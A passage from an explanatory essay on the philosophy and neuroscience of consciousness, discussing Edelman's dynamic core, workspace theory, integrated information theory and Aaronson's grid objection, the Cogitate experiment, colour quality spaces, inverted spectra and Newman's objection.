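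Unlike the earlier measures, Φ also depends on whether elements affect each other. Two lamps on one switch turn on and off together, so their integration is 1 bit. But unscrewing one bulb doesn't affect the other, so their Φ is zero. Tononi calls a group of elements a *complex* if its Φ is above zero and it does not belong to a larger group with a higher Φ. In his theory, complexes are the subjects of experience.

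### Edelman's theory

Edelman held that consciousness is integrated discrimination. In *A theory of consciousness*, an interview recorded in 2005, he said that "consciousness is the qualia; the qualia are the discriminations". Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the warmth of a room or the green of a leaf.

Edelman compared a person with a thermostat. Both register heat, but the thermostat has only two positions. A person who notices that the room is warm may also have just had a car accident, be worrying about a cheque, and be in the middle of another thought. If any of this had been different, she would have been in a different state. For Edelman, feeling warm is being in one such state out of an immense number.

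The mechanism, which Edelman called the *dynamic core*, is a shifting group of neurons in the cortex and the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) that interact strongly with one another. They interact through *re-entry*, in which brain areas continually exchange signals in both directions along many parallel paths. According to Edelman, this differs from feedback, which sends a single error signal round a loop. Re-entry lets an animal connect what it perceives now with what it has learned to value, and so plan ahead. Edelman called the result primary consciousness and thought many animals had it. People also have higher-order consciousness, which uses language and lets them think about the past, the future and themselves.

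Edelman cited the effects of strokes as evidence for the core. Someone who loses V1 is blind but still conscious, whereas a stroke in the thalamus can leave a person permanently in a vegetative state. This is good evidence that consciousness depends on the thalamus. It is weaker evidence for the identity claim, because one thing can depend on another without being the same thing, as a lamp's light depends on its cable.

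A sleeping cook keeps her abilities to discriminate, so having them is not enough for consciousness. Edelman's use of "discrimination" deals with this problem. On his theory, her waking experience is the particular state of her core, and her abilities matter because they determine which other states it rules out. He explains the difference between a sight and a sound in a similar way, by which nerves are involved and where they lead. Whether this accounts for the quality of red is a separate question about the structure of colours.

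Edelman offers a possible reply to the investigators who still want to know what Fred's extra colour looks like. In a 2003 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, he wrote that "a theory to account for a hurricane is not a hurricane". A theory of experience can't give the reader the experience either, because to have someone's discriminations one has to be that person. This explains why the investigators can't get what they want, but it does not answer Chalmers, who asks why being in one state out of a great many should feel like anything, even to the person whose state it is.

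### Does the conscious state do anything?

The 2003 paper contains another claim, which fits badly with the first. Edelman calls the activity of the dynamic core C′ and the conscious state that goes with it C. In the passages collected in the University at Buffalo's *Edelman (2003) quotes* (2009), he says that C′ causes our actions and further activity in the core, whereas C states are "informational even if not causal". Edelman, Gally and Baars (2011), in *Biology of Consciousness*, take the same line. Yet if C′ has effects and C has none, they cannot be the same thing:

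1. The activity of the core causes behaviour.
2. The conscious state does not.
3. If the conscious state were the activity of the core, it would cause whatever that activity causes.
4. So the conscious state is not the activity of the core.

In a review of Edelman's 2004 book *Wider than the Sky*, the philosopher Wesley Cooper points out that Edelman treats qualia as properties of the dynamic core rather than as identical with its states. Property dualists also believe that experience is a property of physical things, so whether Edelman's view differs from theirs depends on how C′, the core's neural activity, guarantees C, conscious experience. Edelman says that C′ "entails" C, which Cooper finds ambiguous. "It is raining" entails "it is not the case that it is not raining" as a matter of logic. Reaching a goal may "entail" a lot of work, but only because of how the world happens to be, and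 someone with magical powers could skip the work. If C′ entails C only in this second sense, a creature could in principle have C′ without C, and experience would be something additional to the neural activity, which Edelman meant to rule out.

On a more charitable reading, C might be the fact that the core's present state excludes a vast number of others. That fact follows from what the core is like, so it adds nothing extra, and it makes sense to call it informational but not causal. Similarly, a coin that lands heads conveys one bit because it could have landed tails, and the bit can't knock over a glass, though the coin can. But this reading makes experience irrelevant to what people do, since how a tomato looks to the cook would play no part in her saying that it looks red.

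The reviewer in Conscious Entities' *A unified theory of consciousness* (2011) was unsure how far Edelman, Gally and Baars wanted to go, and compared consciousness first to billows on the sea, which explain nothing beyond what the movement of the water explains. The second comparison was to a table that is a genuine Hepplewhite (the work of an eighteenth-century cabinetmaker). Being a Hepplewhite doesn't help the table hold up cups, but it may explain why somebody paid so much for it. The reviewer thought the paper leaned towards treating consciousness like the billows, and that our sense of acting for ourselves requires consciousness to explain at least as much as the table's being a Hepplewhite does. One reader asked in the comments how we could be talking about qualia at all if they had no effects. Edelman would answer that speech, like every other activity, comes from C′. But he also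 thought that science needs people's reports of their experience, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust those reports if the experience has no influence on them.

In *Functions of Consciousness*, Anil Seth (2008), another neuroscientist, distinguishes the claim that people could do something without consciousness from the claim that consciousness plays no part in causing it. Edelman holds only the second. He thinks that making such rich discriminations requires brain activity that inevitably brings consciousness with it, so there could be no zombies with brains like ours. Seth compares consciousness, on a weaker version of the second claim, to the thud of the heart, which has effects, since a doctor can hear it, but probably never helped anyone survive. On Edelman's stronger version, consciousness has no effects at all.

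Bernard Baars, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, now opposes the idea that consciousness is a mere side effect. In *Consciousness Has an Integrative Function*, Baars (2026) argues that intense evolutionary pressures shape adaptations and that those pressures are causal. Edelman could agree and say that evolution selected the core's activity, and that consciousness came with it because the activity entails it. It is simpler for a reductionist to drop the claim that consciousness is a mere side effect. If seeing red is a discrimination that the cook's brain makes, it is among the causes of her reaching for the tomato.

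### Integration as availability

Baars is best known for *global workspace theory*, which is a different account of integration. *Theories of Consciousness*, a survey by Block, describes perceptual systems as suppliers of representations, and the mechanisms for reporting, reasoning, evaluating, deciding and remembering as consumers. Most representations reach only a few consumers and stay unconscious. When a representation wins the competition for the workspace, the brain broadcasts it to all the consumers at once. On this theory, a perception is conscious when its content has been made available to them in this way.

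So a tomato's colour is conscious because the cook can use it in many ways, and the number of alternatives it excludes matters less. The theory fits G.Y., who can make only limited use of what he picks up from his blind field. It also explains the dispute over Sperling's letters, most of which were briefly available without having been broadcast.

*Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2011) reviews the evidence for a version of workspace theory that locates the workspace in neurons with long connections, many of them in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. In this version, broadcasting begins with an *ignition*, a sudden burst of activity that amplifies one content and spreads it widely. Edelman, Gally and Baars combined the workspace with the dynamic core, treating the core as the workspace's physical basis. According to Conscious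 Entities, they suggested that having only one core is useful because a single piece of information can quickly reach many subsystems. The reviewer suspected that the benefit comes more from output, since having two plans of action at once would cause trouble for an animal.

A reductionist can accept the workspace theory unchanged. *The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on The Brains Blog, does so and draws a consequence for animals. Other species have broadcasting systems that resemble ours to varying degrees. If experience were a further property, there would be a fact about which of these systems have it. If there is only broadcasting, then once we know how an animal's brain distributes information, the question of whether the animal is *really* conscious may only be about where to draw a line, with nothing left to discover. Many people find this hard to accept about a creature that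 might be in pain.

### Integrated information theory leaves abilities behind

Tononi's theory, now called integrated information theory or IIT, started out close to Edelman's. *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory* traces it from the complexity measure through several versions to the current one, IIT 4.0. As it developed, the theory stopped being about what a system can discriminate.

The change was already under way in 2004, when Tononi remarked that only an outside observer would treat the camera chip as one thing with 2^1,000,000 states. IIT is concerned with how a system's states affect the system itself. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), which Tononi co-wrote, describes consciousness in the current theory as a network's intrinsic ability to influence itself.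 The amount of consciousness depends on how much of this influence would be lost if the network were divided into parts. The theory still describes consciousness as an ability, but no longer as an ability to tell apart things in the world.

IIT's treatment of the photodiode changed too. In 2004, Tononi used it as an example of something that discriminates without seeing. Ten years later, *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, the paper that introduced IIT 3.0, described a "minimally conscious" photodiode with two elements. When enough light falls on the detector, it switches on a second element, which makes the detector more sensitive at the next moment. The new photodiode is hardly better than the old one at telling light from dark, but it counts as conscious because each of its elements affects the other. The same paper argues that elements don't have to be active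 to contribute to an experience, so a network could be conscious while all its units were inactive, provided they could have fired.

Since only the internal causes matter, two systems can have the same abilities and differ in consciousness. Suppose one network passes signals only forwards, from input to output, while another has loops, and both respond to every input in the same way. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) say that the network without loops is not conscious. They say the same about a heap of sand and a group of people. They also say that a digital computer would experience "next to nothing" even if it behaved exactly as we do and ran a faithful simulation of a human brain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory requires physical integration, not just functional integration.

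IIT therefore doesn't support the view that consciousness consists of integrated abilities. If IIT is true, the full facts about a system's abilities don't settle whether it has any experience, so experience is something more than those abilities. It could still be wholly physical. IIT identifies each experience with a structure of causes and effects, which sounds like identity materialism, but Tononi and Koch also call consciousness an intrinsic and fundamental property. Pautz (2018), in *What Is IIT?*, notes that the theory could suit both those who want to reduce consciousness to the physical and those who think it emerges from the physical as something new.

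No behavioural test can settle whether the network with loops has experiences that its twin lacks, because the two behave alike. Settling the question requires evidence from human brains and an argument that what holds for brains also holds for everything else.

### Aaronson's grid

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson attacked that last step, the claim that a high Φ is enough for consciousness. A high Φ is easy to get, because it only takes a network with no weak link, in which any way of cutting it into two large parts severs many connections. Mathematicians call networks that are especially well connected in this way *expanders*, and some of them do only routine work. One of Aaronson's examples was a circuit for a standard method of correcting errors in stored data, which would have a higher Φ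 than a human brain if it were built large enough.

An even simpler example is a flat grid of XOR gates. An XOR gate is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, so changing either input always changes the output. Splitting a square grid of a million gates in half requires cutting about a thousand connections, and splitting one of a hundred million requires cutting about ten thousand. This number grows with the grid, without limit. In *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, Aaronson (2019) used such a grid as an example of something with a higher Φ than a brain. By the theory's standards it would be more conscious than any person, although it doesn't perceive, remember or want anything. Aaronson objected that even if the brain is an expander, meaning a highly connected network, not every expander is a brain.

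Tononi sent a fourteen-page reply titled *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)*, which Aaronson published with his permission in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi restated the objection carefully and then accepted that a large enough grid is conscious. He used the blank wall as an example because looking at one seems to be a very simple experience, yet the viewer sees an expanse in which every spot lies next to others.

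Nobody has an instrument that detects consciousness, so Aaronson thinks that a theory should at least get the clear cases right, and that one that rates a grid as more conscious than a person has failed. Tononi thinks that if a theory explains enough about human brains, we can accept it over our intuitions about grids. Physicists have often accepted theories that contradict intuition, but they could test what those theories predicted about the surprising cases, whereas nobody can check whether a grid has experiences. Tononi also relied on the same kind of intuition in 2004, when he ruled out the camera because nobody would believe it was conscious. It is hard to see why that intuition should count for so much more than the one about the grid.

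The philosopher Adam Pautz raises a different objection, to IIT's claim that Φ measures the *amount* of consciousness. In *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* (2015), he asks what it could mean for a grid with ten times the Φ of your brain to have ten times as much consciousness as you. More vivid colours, a wider field of view and more simultaneous thoughts are different things, and the grid presumably has none of them.

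A reductionist can consistently use the grid as an objection to IIT. The grid is integrated but has almost no ability to discriminate, so on a view like Edelman's there is no reason to think it is conscious. The camera is the opposite case, since it makes many discriminations but nothing integrates them.

### Testing the two theories against each other

Supporters of IIT and of the neuronal workspace theory agreed to a joint test, and researchers committed to neither theory carried it out. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan, including what would count as a failure, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). Ferrante and colleagues, as the Cogitate Consortium, published the results in *Nature* in 2025.

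Of the study's 256 participants, 120 were scanned with fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and 102 with MEG, which records the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were patients with electrodes inside the skull, which give the most precise measurements. Everyone saw clearly visible pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The faces and objects could point left, right or straight ahead. In each block of trials, participants watched for two particular pictures, such as one face and one object, so half the categories were irrelevant to the task. The researchers concentrated on the irrelevant categories to avoid confusing experience with preparing an answer.

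The theories made these predictions:

| Question | IIT | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain carry what people see? | At the back; the front adds nothing. | The prefrontal cortex carries it too. |
| What happens while a picture stays on? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the experience. | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and again when it goes. |
| Which areas work in step? | Early and later visual areas, throughout. | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly. |

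For the first question, the researchers trained a computer program to work out from brain activity what someone was looking at. The program distinguished faces from objects more than 95% of the time using electrodes at the back of the brain, and about 70% of the time using those in the prefrontal cortex. Both were well above the 50% expected by chance, so this result was consistent with both theories. The program could also tell which way a face was turned from the electrodes at the back, but not from the prefrontal ones, which counts against the workspace theory. Adding the prefrontal signals to those from the back never improved the results in the electrode and MEG data. IIT had predicted this, but it is also consistent with the workspace theory.

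The workspace theory did worst on the second question. It predicts a new ignition when a picture disappears, because what people experience changes. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted responses at both its appearance and its disappearance. The same analysis found such pairs at ten electrodes in the visual areas, so the method could detect them. IIT did better, since 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was there. But only 8 of the 53 that responded selectively to faces stayed active that long, and information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face was shown for 1.5 seconds.

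IIT clearly failed on the third question. According to the theory, being connected makes a network conscious, so the visual areas should have stayed synchronized for as long as people saw the picture. They synchronized only briefly, and at lower frequencies than predicted. The workspace theory also failed by the measure chosen in advance. But a second measure, based on whether activity in different areas rises and falls together, did show brief links between the visual areas and the prefrontal cortex at about the right time.

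*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (October 2026) concludes that neither theory's central prediction was fully supported, and notes that the consortium declined to name a winner. Supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

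The experiment tested where and when things happen in the brain. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of either theory could move its mechanism to a different part of the brain and keep its central idea of integrated information or broadcasting. Even a complete success would not have decided between a reductionist and a property dualist. Chalmers, one of the paper's authors, could treat a well-confirmed theory of either kind as a law that connects brain activity with experience.

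The result about faces bears on whether experience consists of what is available for use. Someone who looks at a face for a second and a half presumably sees which way it is turned, and could say so if asked. If the workspace theory is right and the prefrontal cortex is essential to the workspace, that information should have been in that region. Supporters of the theory can reply that the electrodes missed it, or that it stayed in the visual areas, ready for broadcast, because the task did not require it. But if it stayed in the visual areas, either people did not experience which way the face was turned, or Block is right that people experience things that never enter the workspace.

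## Whether qualities such as red are positions in a space of discriminations

On Edelman's theory, a person who sees red is in one brain state out of an immense number, and so is a person who sees green. Each state rules out about as many others, so the number ruled out cannot explain why red looks different from green. A better candidate is the pattern of similarities among colours, in which red is close to orange and pink and far from green. Some philosophers hold that a quality such as red is nothing more than a position in this pattern, and that we can work out the pattern from what a creature can tell apart.

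### From matching to an ordering

An experimenter shows a creature many pairs of stimuli and records which pairs it can tell apart. She then builds an ordering in which stimuli that are hard to tell apart lie close together, and identifies each quality with a place in that ordering. Orange, for example, is whatever lies between red and yellow.

Two patches of colour can match without having the same quality. Suppose the cook can't tell patch A from patch B, or B from a slightly more orange patch C, but can tell A from C. If matching patches always had the same quality, A would have the same quality as B, and B the same as C, so A and C would have the same quality. But she can see that A and C differ.

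The philosopher Nelson Goodman avoided this in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951) with a stricter rule. Two qualities are identical only if they match exactly the same qualities. Writing Mxz for "x matches z",

x = y if and only if, for every z, Mxz ⇔ Myz.

C matches B but not A. By Goodman's rule, A and B are therefore different qualities, although the cook can tell them apart only by comparing each with C. So which quality a patch has depends on many discriminations taken together.

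Matches also provide an order. B is the only patch that matches both of the others, so it lies between them. In a longer row where each patch matches only its neighbours, the end patches have only one match each, so one can identify them and reconstruct the row from either end. The matches don't show which end is redder.

The puzzle about A, B and C is less strange than it seems, because matching depends on a cut-off. Suppose the cook has to pick the more orange of two patches, and the experimenter counts them as matching if she is right less than 75% of the time. If she scores 65% on A and B, and 65% on B and C, signal detection theory predicts about 78% on A and C, because the two small differences add up. With a cut-off of 60%, no two patches would match. A theorist could therefore use her sensitivity as the measure of distance and do without Goodman's rule. But the cook may still say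 that A and B look exactly alike, and if she is right, she discriminates colours more finely than she experiences them.

Distances also determine how many dimensions the ordering needs. If red is one unit from orange, orange one unit from yellow, and red two units from yellow, the three colours fit on a line. If red and yellow are only 1.5 units apart, the three colours form a triangle and need a plane. The colours humans see need at least three dimensions, usually hue, saturation and lightness.

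### Clark and Rosenthal

In *Sensory Qualities* (1993), the philosopher Austen Clark worked out how to derive an ordering of the qualities of one sense, in which more similar qualities lie closer together. In *A Theory of Sentience* (2000), he calls such an ordering a quality space. He distinguishes the red look of an apple from the property of a person's inner state that makes the apple look red. Following Wilfrid Sellars, he calls the second property red*, though the inner state isn't itself red. Sellars assumed only that red*, green* and the others resemble and differ from one another in the same pattern as the colours of objects. This helps a materialist, because brain states can have such a pattern without being coloured. But Clark thinks a theory of sentience must also explain how qualities appear at places, as when someone sees red in one place and green in another.

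Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, builds the space from just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect. The experimenter starts with any colour and varies it by these steps in every direction until a further change makes the stimulus impossible to perceive, which marks an edge of the space. Rosenthal avoids asking people how similar two colours look, because nobody can check such judgements independently. He argues that a person can tell two stimuli apart only if the stimuli produce different mental qualities, so what someone can discriminate shows which qualities they have.

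Real discriminations don't always fit a tidy ordering. Goodman showed that one sample can be just noticeably different from another but not vice versa. Suppose three patches lie at 0, 0.9 and 2.2 on a scale where an observer notices any difference greater than 1. Going up from 0, the first patch she can tell apart from it is the one at 2.2, but going down from 2.2, the first is the one at 0.9. Rosenthal replies that all very fine measurements have irregularities and that scientists have standard ways of adjusting for them.

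Imprecise qualities raise a different problem. *Modeling Mental Qualities* gives the example of something that looks crimson when you look straight at it but red of no particular shade at the edge of your vision. No single point in the space corresponds to that vaguer red. One could use regions instead of points, which changes the geometry but keeps the idea that a quality is a location.

For Rosenthal, discrimination fixes which quality a state has, but doesn't make the state conscious. He cites priming and forced-choice experiments as evidence that people discriminate things without being aware of them, and concludes that mental qualities can also occur without consciousness. In *Qualities and Consciousness*, he contrasts this with the more popular view that mental qualities are always conscious. Berger and Brown, in *Rosenthal's Representationalism*, describe his account as two independent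 theories. Quality-space theory explains the qualities, and higher-order thought theory explains consciousness. On this second theory, a state is conscious when the person has a thought that makes her aware of being in it. If her visual system responded to a tomato with the quality red but she had no such thought, she would see red unconsciously.

A reductionist can still accept the whole account, because having thoughts about one's own states is another ability. Chalmers would ask why having a thought about an unfelt quality should make anyone feel it. Rosenthal begins his answer with the point that we can describe how red appears only as what it's like to see something red. He infers that the appearance depends on the quality's role in perception. The way we describe red doesn't seem enough to support that conclusion. People describe pains as stabbing or burning, but few would conclude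 that a pain consists in its relation to knives and fires.

The theory gives Jackson's investigators part of what they wanted. They can place Fred's extra colour in his space, as far from ordinary red as yellow is from blue, and work out its distance from every other colour. Rosenthal thinks such comparisons can describe a quality even to someone who has never experienced it. If a quality is only a position, investigators who know all the distances know every fact about it.

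### Swapping red and green

John Locke imagined two people whose colour experiences are systematically swapped, so that a tomato looks to one of them the way grass looks to the other. Both call tomatoes red and grass green. If such people could make all the same discriminations, the quality of their experience would be something more than their ability to discriminate.

A simplified set of colours shows how the swap could go unnoticed. Red, yellow, green and blue sit on a ring in that order, each one unit from its neighbours and two units from the colour opposite. They can be rearranged without changing any of these distances. Red can go in any of the four places, and green must then go opposite it. Yellow can take either of the two remaining places, and blue gets the last. So 4 × 2 = 8 of the 24 possible arrangements preserve the distances. One of these leaves every colour where it was.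 The other seven are swaps, including one that exchanges only red and green.

The ring supports an argument against identifying qualities with positions:

1. If a quality is only its position in a pattern of similarities, then qualities whose positions have all the same relations are the same quality.
2. In the ring, red and green have all the same relations. Each has two neighbours at a distance of one and one colour at a distance of two.
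3. Red and green are different qualities.
4. So a quality is not only its position in a pattern of similarities.

A structuralist (someone who identifies qualities with positions) can reject the first premise. The ring has four positions, which is enough for four qualities, even if nothing in the pattern marks one of them as red. Similarly, mathematicians accept that −1 has two square roots, although exchanging them throughout arithmetic makes no equation false. Red and green are also distinct under Goodman's rule, because red matches itself but not green.

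Treating colours as positions in a pattern of discriminations works for one person's colours. But when we compare two people, the pattern doesn't determine which of your four positions corresponds to my red. Either there is no fact about whether your red is like mine, or something besides the pattern determines whether it is.

Human colours do not form an evenly spaced ring. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, and therefore closer to white. Darkened yellow looks brown or olive, while darkened blue still looks blue. Someone whose yellow and blue were swapped would say that a vivid blue patch looked closer to white than a vivid yellow one, and other people would notice the difference.

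### An experiment with 93 colours

How far real colours could be swapped is partly an empirical question. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) tried to match the colours of different groups of people using only how similar each group judged the colours to be to one another. The study belongs to research on "qualia structures", which maps experiences by asking people how alike those experiences are.

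The researchers collected judgements of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind, most of them probably to differences between red and green. They divided people into groups of 128 and estimated how far apart the colours were for each group. A computer then looked for the best way to match one group's colours with another's, without knowing which colours were the same. This method, called *Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport*, looks for a set of matching weights Γ that makes the following sum small:

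Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ.

Here Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colours i and j in the first group, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between k and l in the second. Γᵢₖ is the weight given to matching i with k. Matching i with k and j with l adds little to the sum if the two pairs are about equally far apart. Only after finding the best match did the researchers check whether it paired each colour with itself. These are the averages over 20 random choices of groups:

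| Groups compared | Best match is the same colour | Same colour is among the five best matches |
|---|---|---|
| Both with typical vision | 51% | 94% |
| Both colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| One of each | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

If people's colour space had allowed a wholesale swap, the computer should often have matched red with green or yellow with blue, because those matches would have fitted just as well. Instead it usually matched colours with themselves or close neighbours. When it matched colours between typical and colour-blind groups, it did little better than chance, although the distances between colours were fairly similar overall (a correlation of 0.66). Reds and greens lay close together for the colour-blind groups.

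The result is about groups, and averaging over a group could hide a few people with swapped colours. Each person judged at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, and Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 judgements from each person. They also acknowledge that the judgements may partly reflect what people know about colours. Rosenthal would object to relying on similarity judgements at all, and Kawakita and colleagues suggest that just noticeable differences might give a finer picture.

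People's brains also respond to colours in partly similar ways. In a study described in Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, Bannert and Bartels recorded activity in the visual areas of 15 people and used patterns shared between them to predict which colour a person was looking at. Bartels said the findings could not show how it feels to see red.

### Does the lopsided shape answer Locke?

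The irregular shape of human colour space makes it hard to swap human colours with one another without anyone noticing. That removes the most familiar version of Locke's case, but there are others. A creature might have four evenly spaced hues, and the argument about the ring would apply to it. A swap also doesn't need symmetry if it replaces every colour with a new one. The philosopher Keith Allen argues in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that if you see red differently from me, you may see all the other colours differently too, with every similarity preserved. The colours you see could then be ones I have never experienced, arranged in the same irregular shape.

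Allen presents this as an objection to the claim that people with the same structure have the same experience. Press coverage encouraged that claim, but Kawakita and colleagues don't make it. They say that two people need matching structures to have the same experiences, but that matching structures may not be enough, and they cite language models as an example. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) compared the colour similarities generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people's, and matched the structures without using labels. It does not conclude that the models see colours. If a matching structure were enough, a language model would share most people's experience of red, while a colour-blind person would not.

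Someone who thinks that experience consists of abilities can agree with them, because producing similarity scores for colour codes is a different ability from picking a ripe tomato by its look. But this answer relies on what a creature can do with light and tomatoes, not just on the shape of its colour space.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that any collection of enough things has any structure you like, so structure alone tells us little about them. Kleiner's *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* applies this argument to experience.

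Suppose the cook pairs a spoon on her table with red, a lemon with yellow, a key with green and a cup with blue. She calls two of these things "neighbours" if the colours paired with them are next to each other on the ring. The spoon and the key then each have the lemon and the cup as neighbours. The things on the table now have exactly the same structure as the hues, wherever the cook puts them. In mathematics, a relation is only a set of ordered pairs, which anyone can write down.

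The general proof is just as short. Suppose a relation R holds among the members of some structure, and f pairs those members one to one with the things in a collection C. Define a new relation on C:

R′ = {(f(x), f(y)) : (x, y) ∈ R}.

By construction, C with R′ has the same structure as the original. If "experience has this structure" means only that *some* such relation exists among its qualities, the claim is equally true of any 93 things, whether colours or tomatoes, and we learn from it only how many qualities there are.

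With people, we can point to the relation we mean, such as the likeness they notice between red and orange. Kleiner thinks we cannot do this with creatures that do not share our language, so a theory that covers them must specify the relation some other way. He lists integrated information theory and Rosenthal's account among the theories that face this problem.

Structuralists have several replies. Rudolf Carnap restricted the relations to natural ones, which would exclude the one we made up for the spoon and the lemon. Chalmers accepts this reply and concludes that a description of the world must start from more than logic. Russell answered that we are directly acquainted with some relations, such as those in space and time. Lyre adapts this answer to explain how structures in the brain can represent structures outside it.

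Kleiner prefers to change what it means for experience to have a structure. He uses a definition from *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023), under which the relation itself must have a counterpart in experience, not just the qualities it relates. So colours have a similarity structure only if something about the person's experience corresponds to their similarity. This answers Newman's objection, but a reductionist who adopts the definition still has to explain experienced similarity in terms of abilities.

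A reductionist can instead say that the relation is one of discrimination. Whether a creature can tell two stimuli apart is a fact about causes and effects, which nobody can create by writing down pairs. Rosenthal also identifies red as the quality that lets a person pick out red objects. His version therefore seems less vulnerable to Newman's objection than Kleiner suggests. It also handles the evenly spaced ring, because tomatoes and grass put the cook in different positions.

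If qualities are positions in a space of discriminations, Locke's case is impossible by definition. Two people who make the same discriminations among the same stimuli must experience the same qualities, so one cannot see tomatoes as the other sees grass. Dennett, who treats qualities as dispositions to react, would accept this. Anyone who thinks Locke described a real possibility will say that the theory has left out the quality it was supposed to explain.

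### Structure inside the experience

Two papers from August 2026 propose that each quality has a structure of its own. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, hold that all quality is structure, by which they mean the structure within a single experience. On their view, red resembles orange because of what each is like in itself. Similarly, carbon and silicon behave alike in some ways because of their internal structure, since each has four outer electrons.

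Grasso and colleagues' most developed example is the way visual space feels extended. A person attending to a blank page can pick out regions of it, which they call spots. Spots contain smaller spots, overlap their neighbours, and combine with them into larger ones. They argue that a grid of units connected in both directions, much like parts of the visual cortex, has causes and effects arranged in the same way. According to integrated information theory, the felt extension is that causal structure.

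Colour is harder, because nobody can divide redness into parts by introspection. Grasso and colleagues conjecture that each colour corresponds to a kernel, their name for the causal structure of a small, densely connected group of cells. They describe this part of the work as a proof of concept and an open research programme.

In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) ask whether similarity judgements could help. They call the Qualia Structure method extrinsic because it describes each experience by its relations to others. Its supporters appeal to the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory. According to the lemma, an object's relations to all objects in its category determine what it is, up to isomorphism (sameness of structure). The lemma applies to objects within one category, much as Goodman's rule applies to qualities within one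 person, so it doesn't follow that two people whose colours have the same pattern of relations experience the same colours.

Hendren and colleagues suggest using the measured similarities as a guide. Researchers would first identify the cells involved in seeing colours and calculate a causal structure for each colour. They would then check whether these structures resemble one another as the colours do, for example whether red's structure is closer to orange's than to blue's. So far this is only a plan. The relevant cells are not well known, the calculations are very demanding, and Hendren and colleagues call the colour kernel a placeholder.

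They also believe that intrinsic structure answers Newman's objection, since the relations between colours would depend on what each colour is. Kleiner disagrees, because integrated information theory supplies a mathematical structure without specifying which features of experience its parts represent. The theory does have an advantage on the physical side, where its relations are causal rather than arbitrary sets of pairs. But it also needs an interpretation to connect those relations with experience, and so far it has a proposed one for space but not for red.

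The difference from Rosenthal is clearest for a creature that only ever sees one colour. It might tell light from darkness, but if its discriminations alone fix its qualities, as Rosenthal holds, nothing makes that colour red rather than blue. If quality is intrinsic, the colour could still be red. Hendren and colleagues add that the system must be capable of other states, even if it never enters them.

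Grasso and colleagues predict that changing the causal structure of someone's brain should change their experience, even if brain activity and behaviour stay comparable. For example, changing the connections between cells for nearby places in the visual field should change how far apart those places look. They say that failing to find such changes would count against the theory. But an experimenter can learn that the distance looks different only if the person reports it or shows it in some other way, and a reductionist will then point out that the person's abilities have changed too.

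## The argument that nothing is left once the abilities are taken away

Besides the visitor who asks where the University is, Ryle describes a foreigner watching his first game of cricket. The foreigner learns what the bowlers, batsmen, fielders, umpires and scorers do, but says he can't see whose job it is to supply the famous team spirit. Nobody has that job, because team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do the jobs they already have. A fielder who chases a ball keenly isn't doing something else in addition to chasing it.

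Ryle calls this a category mistake, which means treating something as one more item of a kind it doesn't belong to. A shopper who buys a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove can't count the pair as a third purchase. Such mistakes can make ordinary things seem mysterious. Someone who thinks of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen will never meet him, and may come to imagine "a ghost who is everywhere yet nowhere". Ryle thought Descartes had made this mistake about the mind. Descartes saw that mechanics could not describe thinking and feeling, and concluded that they must be extra processes, much like mechanical ones but outside space.

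Team spirit in cricket is a closer comparison for experience than the University is, because it is a way of doing things and not a whole made of parts. Ryle says it isn't the same thing as bowling or catching, and the same eleven players could stand in the same places without it. But a spectator who knew exactly how they ran, threw and encouraged one another would know whether they had it. If experience is like this, the cook's seeing red is a matter of how she sorts, remembers and reaches, and someone who asks for the experience as well is making the same mistake as a spectator who looks for team spirit apart from how the team plays.

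These examples illustrate the mistake, but they don't show that anyone who asks about experience is making it. Chalmers asks why the brain's operations come with a feel, not whether there is another operation alongside memory and attention. People still make Ryle's charge, as in Figs in Winter's *The Hard Problem is a category mistake* (2026), but the charge needs an argument that experience resembles team spirit. Dennett, who had been Ryle's student, looked for such an argument in his own experience.

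### Dennett's subtraction

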